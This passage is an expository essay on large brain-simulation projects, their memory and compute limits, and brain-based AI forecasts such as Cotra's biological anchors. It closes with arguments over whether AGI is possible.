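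Nobody had a wiring map of this tissue, so the modellers generated one. They placed neurons of 60 different shapes at the densities anatomists had measured. They divided each neuron into many compartments and tuned its ion channels until it fired like real cells in laboratory recordings. The program put a possible synapse wherever the branches of two neurons came close enough, then removed many of these until the density matched experiments.

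The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of living cortex. To imitate the movement of a whisker, the team injected current into the cells of the incoming nerve fibres, and the simulated cortex responded much as it does in animals, on a scale of milliseconds. When they suppressed chosen neurons, the model reproduced the results of experiments that had silenced such cells with light. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* criticises the whisker test because the model represents a part of the cortex that does not mainly deal with whiskers. The team also filled gaps in the rat data with measurements from mice.

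Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist and critic of the project, objected that this method produces a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense" but doesn't show that any real brain has those connections. As with the worm, many combinations of settings can produce similar activity.

The Allen Institute in Seattle built a smaller model that relied more on recordings from the tissue it represents. Billeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a column of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 point neurons so that the detailed ones would not be at an artificial edge. The model can take any film as input. Its builders compared its firing rates and preferences for particular directions of movement with recordings from living mice, and independent experiments later confirmed some of its predictions about wiring. But a 2023 study found that the model's pattern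 of electrical currents was wrong. The researchers improved it by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas.

### Two human-sized runs

The cerebellum takes up a tenth of the human brain's volume but contains 69 billion of its 86 billion neurons. Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a network with almost as many neurons as the cerebellum on Japan's K computer. They tested it on the optokinetic response, a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. The firing rate of its Purkinje cells, which carry the cerebellar cortex's output, varied between 50 and 80 spikes a second. This is plausible, since experimenters have recorded rates of 20 to 100 in various animals, but such a wide range makes it a weak test.

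This network had nearly 80% as many neurons as a human brain, and what its builders tested was part of an eye reflex.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated all 86 billion neurons of the human brain in what they call the Digital Twin Brain. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that they ran it for about five minutes of biological time. That takes about ten hours at 1/120 of real-time speed.

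To set the model's parameters, the Fudan team used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They first fitted a smaller network of 200 million neurons, used the results as a starting point for the larger network, and then adjusted the larger network to match scans of a person judging pictures. The simulated signals correlated with the real ones at about 0.75 across the cortex and above 0.98 in the regions that received the input. The higher correlation is weaker evidence than it appears if the recorded signals were driving those regions.

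The closest the model came to behaviour was predicting how people had rated the emotional content of pictures. After training, its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.655, accounting for about 43% of the variation (0.655² ≈ 0.43). The model had been fitted to brain activity from people who were reacting to the pictures and judging them, so this result does not show that the model itself felt anything about the pictures or even judged them. A small statistical program trained on the same scans would be a useful comparison. If it predicted the ratings equally well, the 86 billion neurons would have added nothing to the prediction.

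### Wiring drawn from statistics

According to Schons, the wiring of the "digital twin" comes from a scan of one of the researchers' brains, but a scan contains very little of the information needed to make the copy that the name suggests.

The scans divide the brain into blocks three millimetres on a side. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains about 44,000 such blocks, so each holds nearly 2 million neurons on average. The scans are used to estimate how many neurons are in each block and how likely one block is to connect to another. They can't show which neuron connects to which, so the program chooses each neuron's partners according to these probabilities.

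Suppose it gives a neuron 400 incoming connections from the 1.9 million neurons in its own block. If the program drew the whole network again by the same rules, the average number of these connections that would reappear is

400 × 400 / 1,900,000 ≈ 0.08

or about one for every 12 neurons. The two networks would have the same statistics and almost none of the same local wiring. By contrast, two worms of the same age share at least half of their synaptic connections. If a person's memories depend on particular connections, as most neuroscientists believe, then the memories of the man in the scanner are not in the simulation.

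Fitting the model to brain activity does not recover the lost wiring. Each functional MRI signal averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a huge number of different networks would produce the same signal. A better scan of this kind would narrow the choice only slightly. The wiring has to be mapped with microscopes, and the largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail by 2025 was about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. Software found 150 million synapses in it, but when the team released the map, people had checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so cells.

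Random wiring is good enough for some purposes. It gave the jellyfish modellers a working swimming signal because nearly every neuron in the net they modelled does the same job. A randomly wired cortex might also help researchers study how average firing rates change when inhibition weakens. But random wiring fails for anything that depends on specific connections, including what a particular brain has learned.

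### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates 0.1 petaFLOP/s for a mouse brain. One H100 chip in xAI's Colossus cluster can do about ten times that, at least in low-precision arithmetic. Even the website's higher estimate would take only five to ten such chips at full speed.

Memory is a bigger problem. At 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, 70 million neurons need

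70 million × 15 kilobytes ≈ 1 terabyte

70 million × 30 kilobytes ≈ 2 terabytes

A leading GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the simulation needs four to eight GPUs to hold the network, although a fraction of one could do the arithmetic at the lower estimate. Schons estimates that in practice a mouse brain would need about 20 GPUs and a human brain about 20,000.

Even when the network fits in memory, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. When a neuron fires, the program has to look up each of its synapses, fetch the strength from memory, and add it to the receiving cell's input. This is very little arithmetic for each number fetched. Suppose a chip can perform a million billion operations a second but can fetch only two thousand billion numbers in that time. To stay fully used, it must use each number 500 times. Programs that run large language models can come closer to this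 by processing many pieces of text at once with the same weights. In a spiking network, each synapse gets its own signal at its own moment, so the program has much less opportunity to reuse the numbers it fetches.

Splitting the network across chips adds another delay, because a spike on one chip may have targets on hundreds of others. The Fudan team wrote an algorithm that placed neurons so that fewer signals crossed between GPUs, but Schons still identifies the connections between GPUs as the bottleneck that kept the run so far below real time.

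Memory also limited how realistic the Fudan network could be. Its 14,012 GPUs had 16 gigabytes each, for a total of 224 terabytes. That is 4.7 bytes for each of the network's 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third of what IBM had per synapse in 2009. The simulated neurons averaged about 560 synapses each, which Schons considers five to ten times too few. The human neocortex alone, the largest part of the cortex, has an estimated 164 trillion synapses, more than three times as many as the entire simulated brain.

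Faster processors will not fix this by themselves. The speed of arithmetic has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and that of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, this makes

- 3⁵ = 243 times more arithmetic
- 1.6⁵ ≈ 10 times faster memory
- 1.4⁵ ≈ 5 times faster links

A program can save work by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. The usual method updates everything every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second, but a synapse that receives five spikes a second needs only five updates. The total saving is smaller because neurons may still need regular updates, but the 2025 report estimates it at a couple of orders of magnitude. Neuromorphic chips such as TrueNorth work this way, although few of neuroscientists' GPU programs do.

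None of these limits rules out a human-sized simulation. A simulated human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory at the mouse simulation's 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, and the American supercomputer El Capitan has over 5.4 petabytes. More detailed neuron models would need more memory, and nobody knows how much detail is enough.

### What the neuron counts measure

These runs show that engineers can spread a network of billions of units over many thousands of processors and keep it running. But neuron count is a poor measure of intelligence. A cat can hunt, recognise its owner and remember where it last found food. IBM's networks did none of this, either at the size of a cat's brain or at six times the size of a human brain.

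An untrained language model has as many weights as a trained one and needs as much computation to produce a word, but its weights are still random, so the words are gibberish. Most of the brain-sized simulations are like the untrained model because their connections come from statistics rather than learning. The synapses in IBM's cat-sized network could change, but a learning rule is of little use without a task or surroundings to learn from.

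These simulations don't show that size is unimportant. A network with a human brain's actual wiring might need most of its 86 billion neurons to think, and none of the simulations tested that. The simulated networks were only roughly wired and had no body, so their lack of intelligence was to be expected and is no evidence that a faithful copy would fail too. For the same reason, a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain is not a sign that human-level AI is close.

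The runs also weaken the sceptic's premise that people who cannot simulate a small nervous system cannot simulate a far larger one. The premise is plausible only for emulation, because in the looser sense of "simulate" researchers have already simulated far larger nervous systems several times without a faithful simulation of a worm.

The builders' aims were mostly more modest than the headlines. In *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter*, Modha (2009) presented the cat-sized run as a sign that a "cognitive computing chip" was feasible. IBM did hope eventually to match the brain's abilities in perception and action, but Horst Simon of Berkeley Lab, one of the team, said at the time that "we still have a long way to go". TrueNorth followed in 2014, with a million neurons and 256 million synapses on each chip, so the work succeeded as engineering. The 2025 report classes human-sized simulations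 as "feasibility studies". Blue Brain's purpose was neuroscience. Schons credits it with useful tools and data but notes that several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

The Allen Institute gave similar reasons in May 2026 for wanting to emulate a human brain. An emulation could let scientists run experiments without scarce brain tissue, study diseases such as Alzheimer's, and screen drugs. The institute also hopes the results will make AI more efficient. It reports estimates that full emulations of a zebrafish and a fly are three to eight years away, and thinks a human one is probably a few decades away.

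A mouse would be the natural choice for testing whether a large simulation can do what an animal does. The test would require a virtual mouse that sees, moves and gets hungry under the control of its simulated brain. According to Schons, nobody had built a rodent body controlled by a brain model by October 2025, although Blue Brain had been simulating rat cortex for most of the previous twenty years.

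## Forecasts that measure AI against the brain's computation

Most people who forecast AI by comparing it with the brain count operations instead of neurons. They estimate how many operations a second a computer would need to equal a brain, and then when a computer that fast will be affordable. Published estimates range from about 10¹³ to 10⁴³ operations a second, largely because "equal" can mean either emulating a brain or just matching what it does by any method.

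### The cost of emulating a brain

The best-known estimates for emulation come from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which they wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. For each level of detail they listed what a program would have to keep track of, and multiplied:

FLOP/s = things tracked × operations per update × updates per second

At the level of electrophysiology, the program divides each neuron into about ten thousand compartments and calculates the currents through its membrane. This gives 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² FLOP/s. In the last column of the table, the earlier date applies if prices follow the trend for supercomputers, and the later date applies if they follow the trend for ordinary computers.

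| Level of detail | Things tracked | Updates a second | FLOP/s | When $1 million buys enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹³ | 100 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁶ | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| Small molecules of metabolism | 10¹⁸ | 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
| Proteins | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | 10²⁶ | 2048 or 2093 |
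| Positions of protein complexes | 10²¹ | 1 million | 10³⁰ | 2063 or 2119 |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

(The 10¹⁶ for electrophysiology counts ten variables in each of 10¹⁵ compartments, and the cost is per compartment. The roadmap's own entries for spiking neurons multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. Schons also arrives at about 10¹⁹ for a human brain made of simple model neurons.)

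According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in the workshop behind the roadmap considered 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ the most plausible figures. Even these differ by a factor of ten million. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the price of computing to fall tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, so an emulation that needs metabolism would become affordable 26 to 45 years later than one that needs only spikes. Faster chips won't resolve which level of detail is right, because that depends on which biological details matter.

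Actual prices were between their forecasts. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, puts a V100 graphics chip at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for roughly $10,000, so $1 million of chips gave about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2020. The supercomputer trend implied that the same money would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2019, while the trend for ordinary computers implied only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 2023.

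The dates in the table are best read as the earliest an emulation could run, since they assume someone has already collected the data. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that computers could already simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies with compartment models.

### The cost of matching one

The roboticist Hans Moravec tried to estimate the cost of doing what the brain does. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

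1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. That is only 1,000 per neuron, which he acknowledged was "probably not enough to simulate an actual neuron". He had in mind efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

The weak step is scaling up by size. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count gives a total of only 10¹². He had scaled that way in an earlier estimate, which *Robot Predictions Evolution* gives as 10¹³. He also had to assume that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computation for its size as the retina.

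*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) made a good hardware forecast. It expected cheap machines to have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s, and the V100 reached about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s by then. The paper's estimate counted instructions rather than floating-point operations, but it is too rough for the difference to matter much. A V100 still could not think like a person, because its owners had no program that would make it do so.

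For his report to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One is to add up what the brain's parts do. If a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each receives one spike a second, and responding to a spike takes 10 operations, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This is far below the roadmap's figure for spiking neurons, partly because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed ten times as many synapses and updated them a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike had arrived.

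Another method uses physics to set a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

If the brain has to erase at least one bit for every useful operation, it can't perform more useful operations than the number of bits it erases. Carlsmith finds this argument persuasive but not conclusive.

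Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, and gave less than a 10% chance that doing so would take more than 10²¹. A single H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵. But his estimates assume the right software and enough memory to supply the data. A better program than the brain's might need much less computation. He stressed that his figures do not imply human-level AI soon.

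### A deep network for one neuron

The low estimates depend on treating neurons as fairly simple. To test this assumption, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron from a rat's cortex. They sent random spikes into the model's synapses and trained each network to predict from the same input when the modeled cell would fire, to the nearest millisecond.

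They began with an integrate-and-fire neuron, which a network with a single hidden unit could imitate almost perfectly. For the pyramidal cell, ordinary fully connected networks failed at every depth and width the team tried. A network that detects patterns over time succeeded, accounting for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage, but it needed seven layers of 128 channels each.

The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), puts the number of layers required at five to eight and attributes this depth to NMDA receptors. These channels respond to both a transmitter and the local voltage, so activity at one synapse changes the effect of neighbouring synapses. When the researchers removed the receptors from the model cell, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

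A rough calculation shows what this could mean for a whole brain. Seven layers of 128 channels have six sets of 128 × 128 connections between them. If each connection needs one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, a neuron costs

6 × 128 × 128 × 2 × 1,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁸ FLOP/s

The 17 billion human neurons outside the cerebellum would then need about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. Such networks would actually need more computation because this estimate leaves out the layer that receives the input, although many neurons are probably simpler than this one.

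The experiment counts against emulating a cortex with point neurons. It also suggests that an emulation may not have to calculate every compartment, because the trained network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model it imitated.

This result tells us much less about how much computation intelligence requires. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, infers that people who ignore it will probably underestimate the computing power of animal brains relative to artificial networks. That is a fair inference if a brain uses most of each neuron's complexity. But copying a device usually takes more resources than doing its job. It would also take many living neurons to reliably copy an artificial neuron, which multiplies numbers to several decimal places, yet this would not show that computers are more intelligent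 than animals. A more direct test would be to build artificial networks from units that behave like pyramidal cells and see whether they learn more per operation than ordinary networks do.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore asked in a 2020 report how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, which *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on the blog Cold Takes, defines as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future".

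Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of training is enough to produce general intelligence. Since nobody knows what counts as the brain's training, she used six answers, or "anchors". Epoch AI describes the simplest, the lifetime anchor, as the computation a brain performs from birth to the age of 32. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so with Carlsmith's central figure

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

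The evolution anchor instead counts all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. A third anchor uses the size of the genome. Cotra put most weight on the other three, which estimate what it takes to train an artificial network that does as much computation per second as a brain:

training FLOP = F × N × H

F is the computation for each second of experience, and N is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the network. H, the horizon, is the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether the network did well. Suppose F is 10¹⁵ and N is 10¹³. With a horizon of one second, training takes 10²⁸ FLOP. A research task might have a horizon of a million seconds, or about 12 days, which raises the total to 10³⁴ FLOP.

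Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%, and she did not use the raw product. According to the French AI safety centre CeSIA, the anchor comes to about 10²⁷ FLOP, and her median was about 10²⁸. The 10²⁷ figure could reflect either a brain running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s or a thousandfold allowance for human engineering being less efficient than nature. CeSIA's summary does mention that human designs tend to compare badly with nature's.

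AI developers have since passed the raw figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4 in 2025. These are 20 and 500 times the lifetime figure. A forecast of broad, somewhat human-like abilities at around this scale would have looked good in 2023, when GPT-4 could write competently about almost anything, but a forecast of a machine that could replace most workers would have been wrong. Cotra's own median remains untested, because even Grok 4 used only a twentieth of that computation.

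The same calculation for the worm shows how little the anchor has to do with emulation. At 90 million to 1.2 billion FLOP/s, a worm's nervous system performs between 10¹⁴ and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP over its two-week life. An ordinary graphics card does that in under three minutes. Computers passed the worm's lifetime anchor decades ago, but no one has yet emulated the worm.

Cotra combined three trends to turn a computation requirement into a date. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed, while cheaper hardware and larger budgets increase how much developers can buy. Suppose developers need 10⁴ times more computation than they have, and each trend narrows the gap by a factor of two every 2.5 years. They need log₂ 10⁴ ≈ 13.3 doublings and get three every 2.5 years, so they meet the requirement in about 11 years. If the gap is 10⁸, they need about 22 years. In this example, an error of four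 orders of magnitude in the estimate of the brain's computation shifts the date by only 11 years, which is why such rough estimates can be useful.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. By the time of Grok 4, the computation used to train the largest models had grown about 1,700-fold, doubling roughly every six months. At that pace, developers would close a 10⁴-fold gap in less than seven years, even without better algorithms.

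*Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Cotra's calculation gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought these dates were too late and the method itself was unsound. He made his case in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, through invented conversations with earlier forecasters. In the first, set in 1988, Moravec predicts that strong AI will arrive in about 2010. This may be unfair to Moravec, who says he expected a $10,000 computer with the brain's power by about 2020 or 2030.

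Yudkowsky's main point survives the quibble. How much computation a task needs depends on what the programmer knows. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a phone can now play better while examining far fewer. Written as an equation,

computation an AI needs = k × computation the brain uses

and k depends on the methods that developers have at the time. If k could be anything from a thousandth to a billion, an accurate figure for the brain barely narrows the answer. Evolution found one way to build intelligence, and nothing ties the efficiency of its method to the efficiency of a method that engineers will find.

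Defenders of the anchors reply that Cotra was trying to set limits on the date more than to pinpoint it. If a known method would work with 10³⁴ FLOP, and developers will be able to afford that by 2050, then AI should arrive by about 2050 even without better ideas, and sooner with them. Yudkowsky anticipates this reply in the essay and answers that better ideas are sure to come, even though nobody can say which, so a forecast shouldn't be centred on a limit that leaves them out. Cotra did include steady improvement in algorithms, so the remaining dispute is over how much to allow for sudden breakthroughs.

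Yudkowsky is right that matching the brain's computation is not a threshold at which intelligence appears, and GPT-4 is evidence for this. But he overstates the case if he means that the estimates carry almost no information. If matching the brain took 10²⁵ FLOP/s, even one lifetime of computation would total 10³⁴ FLOP, and a forecaster in 2020 would have had good reason to expect a long wait. Carlsmith's work makes such a high requirement unlikely. Yudkowsky's objection is also stronger against the worm benchmark than against the anchors, because a failed worm model provides no information about k.

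### Parameters and synapses

People also compare the number of parameters in AI models with the number of synapses in brains. A parameter is a number that training adjusts. Most parameters in an artificial network are connection strengths, so they seem to correspond to synapses.

Schons estimates that the largest AI models of late 2025 had about 10¹² parameters, and allows 100 to 10,000 parameters for a simple digital neuron. A mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, would then have between 7 × 10⁹ and 7 × 10¹¹ parameters, and a human brain over 1,000 times as many. By this measure, the largest AI models were slightly larger than the upper estimate for a mouse brain. They could draft a contract, which no mouse can do, but that ability was no reason to expect them to navigate a physical space as a mouse does.

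The comparison misleads partly because programs reuse parameters. An image program can detect edges by applying the same nine numbers, arranged in a 3 × 3 grid, at every point of the picture. A retina can't move its synapses from point to point, so it would need nine million synapses to do the same at a million points.

A synapse can also hold more than a single number. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very likely that a simple weight is not enough to model a synapse, and that a few changing variables would cover most of what experimenters had observed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes for the brain. By comparison, a model with 10¹² parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

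Building a model with as many parameters as a human brain has synapses would mainly show that developers could afford the memory to store it. They may never build one, because they can also improve a model by training it longer or on better data.

### When emulation itself might arrive

Forecasts of brain emulation have to account for biology as well as computing. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) ran a simulation many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain quantities, and counted how often emulation arrived by each date. Each run modeled the brain at a chosen level of detail, usually close to electrophysiology, with a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Sandberg found a significant chance of human emulation before 2064, if it is feasible. Emulation tended to arrive early in runs where a coarse model was good enough.

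Schons gave new estimates in 2026, based on dozens of conversations with experts and on trends in the technology. He estimates that a well-validated simulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish would take three to eight years, the same range the Allen Institute reports, and cost about $100 million. A convincing mouse simulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay the human simulation to as late as nearly 2100.

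Schons is optimistic mainly because wiring maps have become cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research funder, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that paying people to correct the software's mistakes would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program that reduces this work about 80-fold, which would cut that cost to between $90 million and $260 million. Schons says in one place that a map of a whole mouse brain might now cost $100 million, and in another that the first would cost in the low hundreds of millions. The higher figure fits the arithmetic better. Laboratories can also use a polymer to swell brain tissue to about twenty times its size, so researchers can trace the connections with ordinary light microscopes.

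Recording is the larger obstacle. Schons says experimenters in the 1980s could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second, and can now film a million cells 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. The rate has therefore doubled about every 2.8 years. He puts the rate needed for a whole mouse brain at 14 billion and for a human brain at 17.2 trillion. If the trend continued, experimenters would reach the mouse in about 26 years and the human in about 55, well after his optimistic dates. He expects modellers to avoid the need for such recording by inferring each cell's activity from its structure and molecules, which he admits is speculative. If the inference doesn't work, his dates for mammals are much too early.

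Schons expects AI to speed up some steps greatly, but doubts that these gains will multiply through a process with dozens of sequential steps. Chemicals need time to soak into tissue, and better planning won't change that. The amount of imaging is also enormous. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹ cubes ten nanometres wide, and a microscope that images 200 million of them a second would need 190,000 years. A project could use thousands of faster microscopes in parallel, but someone would have to build them first.

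These delays are central to a 2026 argument over whether emulation could arrive before advanced AI. Some people who worry about AI have hoped it would, because an emulated human brain might share human values. Schons began his research with a similar hope but is now less sure, because AI is advancing so quickly. Doubters add that the first human emulations would probably be generic brains assembled from many people's data, and that they could not form lasting memories without a good model of how synapses change. Even if advanced AI arrived first and took over the project, it would have to test the method on mice before risking a human brain, and those tests could easily take a year.

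The best argument that emulation could come first is that hardly anyone has tried it. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Spending on the scale of AI investment would surely speed it up, but most of that money would have to come before anyone had shown that the method works on a fly.

The ordering claim is sensible for emulation. Schons thinks researchers must master a small brain before a human one, and few funders would pay tens of billions for a technique that had failed on a fish. Some of the dates also seem to support the sceptic about AI in general. If an emulated fly arrives by 2034 and transformative AI arrives in 2052, Cotra's median, the fly comes first by at least 18 years.

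Even if a simulated fly comes before AI, it may not be necessary for AI. Cotra's calculation uses the brain's computing power, the efficiency of algorithms, the price of hardware and the size of budgets. A working simulation could improve the estimate of the brain's computing power by showing how much detail a neuron needs. That would make the forecast more precise without bringing AI any closer. If every attempt to emulate a fly failed for lack of data, her date for AI would not change.

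## Whether intelligence requires copying an organism

Cotra's forecast assumes that engineers can build an intelligent machine to their own design. The argument from the worm assumes the opposite, that building one requires copying a brain, or at least knowing enough to copy one. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith defend this second assumption on mathematical grounds, and Johannes Jaeger of the University of Vienna gives a biological argument for a slightly different conclusion.

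### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Human-level AI will never exist, according to Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book from 2023. In simplified form, they reason like this:

1. AGI would need technology at least as intelligent as a person.
2. The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
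4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and think engineers will never match even a crow's general intelligence. This goes much further than the argument from the worm, which implies only that human-level AI is far off.

In a complex system, by their account, the next step can depend on the whole history, not just the last step or two. The average outcome can also be very different from the typical one. Suppose a gambler's money grows by 50% or shrinks by 40% each round, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, it grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a typical gambler wins about half the time, and one win plus one loss multiplies the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, the average has grown about 130-fold,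 while the typical gambler has about half a percent (0.9⁵⁰) of the original stake.

A statistician who knew only the average would badly misjudge almost every gambler. A few lines of code can simulate this game exactly, so a computer can run a process even when its average is misleading. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the gambling rules are simple and fixed, whereas people in a conversation keep changing the rules. That makes conversation harder to learn from data, but it doesn't prove that no program can learn it.

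Mathematicians have proved that certain programs can't exist. Landgrebe and Smith give the halting problem as an example. Suppose a program H could determine whether any program would ever stop. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that D will run forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist, whatever mathematics people invent in future.

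Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind and show at most that no known method can model a complex system perfectly. To argue that nobody will ever find such a method, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought it impossible. Rapaport also notes that the complex systems textbook they use most calls such systems "algorithmic" and rejects the view that they are incomprehensible.

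### Is a perfect model necessary?

Rapaport's more important objection is to the second step. Like the 2025 survey of brain emulation, he distinguishes matching what a system does from doing it in the same way, and he thinks most AI researchers want only the former. There is also no standard human brain to copy. People vary widely in intelligence, and a machine only has to fall within the human range.

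It doesn't have to be perfect either. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers aren't that reliable, and that the cars should be judged by the total number of serious accidents. If people caused 100 over some distance and automated cars caused 60, the automated cars would be safer, even if ten of the 60 were of a kind no human driver would cause.

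He adds that a model has to leave things out to be useful. An animal that attended to everything around it would be too overwhelmed to act. People manage in a complex world with incomplete knowledge, so incompleteness alone can't stop a machine from doing the same.

Landgrebe and Smith also object that the errors in approximations grow exponentially. This seems more like the problem of forecasting storms, though Rapaport takes it as a claim about how much computation a model needs. Suppose a simulated brain starts with an error of one part in a billion, and the error doubles every second. Since 2³⁰ is about a billion, the error is as large as the signal after 30 seconds. From then on, the copy may say something the original person would not have said. But what it says can still be sensible, and the person might also have said something else after a small disturbance, such as a lorry driving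 past. Growing errors make it impossible to predict one person's words, but a machine doesn't have to do that to be intelligent.

Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to a proof that no ladder can reach the moon, which overlooks rockets. The comparison is slightly unfair, because they consider and reject other routes to AGI. His reply defeats the claim that AGI is impossible, but it doesn't show that AGI is near or even feasible.

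Landgrebe and Smith's book also makes a claim that is easier to test, that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network whose replies would suit any given conversation. By July 2023 Rapaport could answer that ChatGPT arguably gave such replies already, although he doubted that it understood them. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the claim is much harder to defend now. Landgrebe and Smith could still deny that the models understand anything, but that is a separate claim.

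### Jaeger on what makes a cell an agent

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, starts from *autopoiesis*, biologists' term for the way a cell makes itself. The cell's metabolism produces the building blocks of its proteins and membranes. The proteins fold into working shapes only under the right chemical conditions. The membrane maintains those conditions with the help of transport proteins, which the cell also has to make.

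From this he draws several contrasts between cells and computers. A cell has a goal that nobody gave it, to stay alive, whereas a program's goals ultimately come from people. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, but in a cell the two can't be separated, because the genes specify the enzymes that read them.

The last contrast is between a *small world*, where every problem is well defined, and a *large world*, where most are not. To solve a problem by searching through possible answers, a program needs to know which facts are relevant. But finding them is itself a search, which needs its own limits, and so on without end. Even a bacterium copes with this, because it has evolved mechanisms that distinguish food from poison. Jaeger thinks algorithms never face the problem, because they exist only in small worlds that people have defined for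 them.

He accepts that algorithms can outperform people at well-defined tasks, including chess, scheduling and long mathematical proofs. But he thinks they can't set their own goals, use common sense, handle ambiguity or find new ways of representing a problem. He considers AGI extremely unlikely within the current approach, and predicts that if anyone ever creates it, it will be in a biology laboratory.

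Jaeger is right that a program has nothing at stake comparable to a cell's survival. If "agent" means something that maintains itself, today's AI systems aren't agents. But people do useful intellectual work towards goals set by others, so a machine could do such work without any desire to survive.

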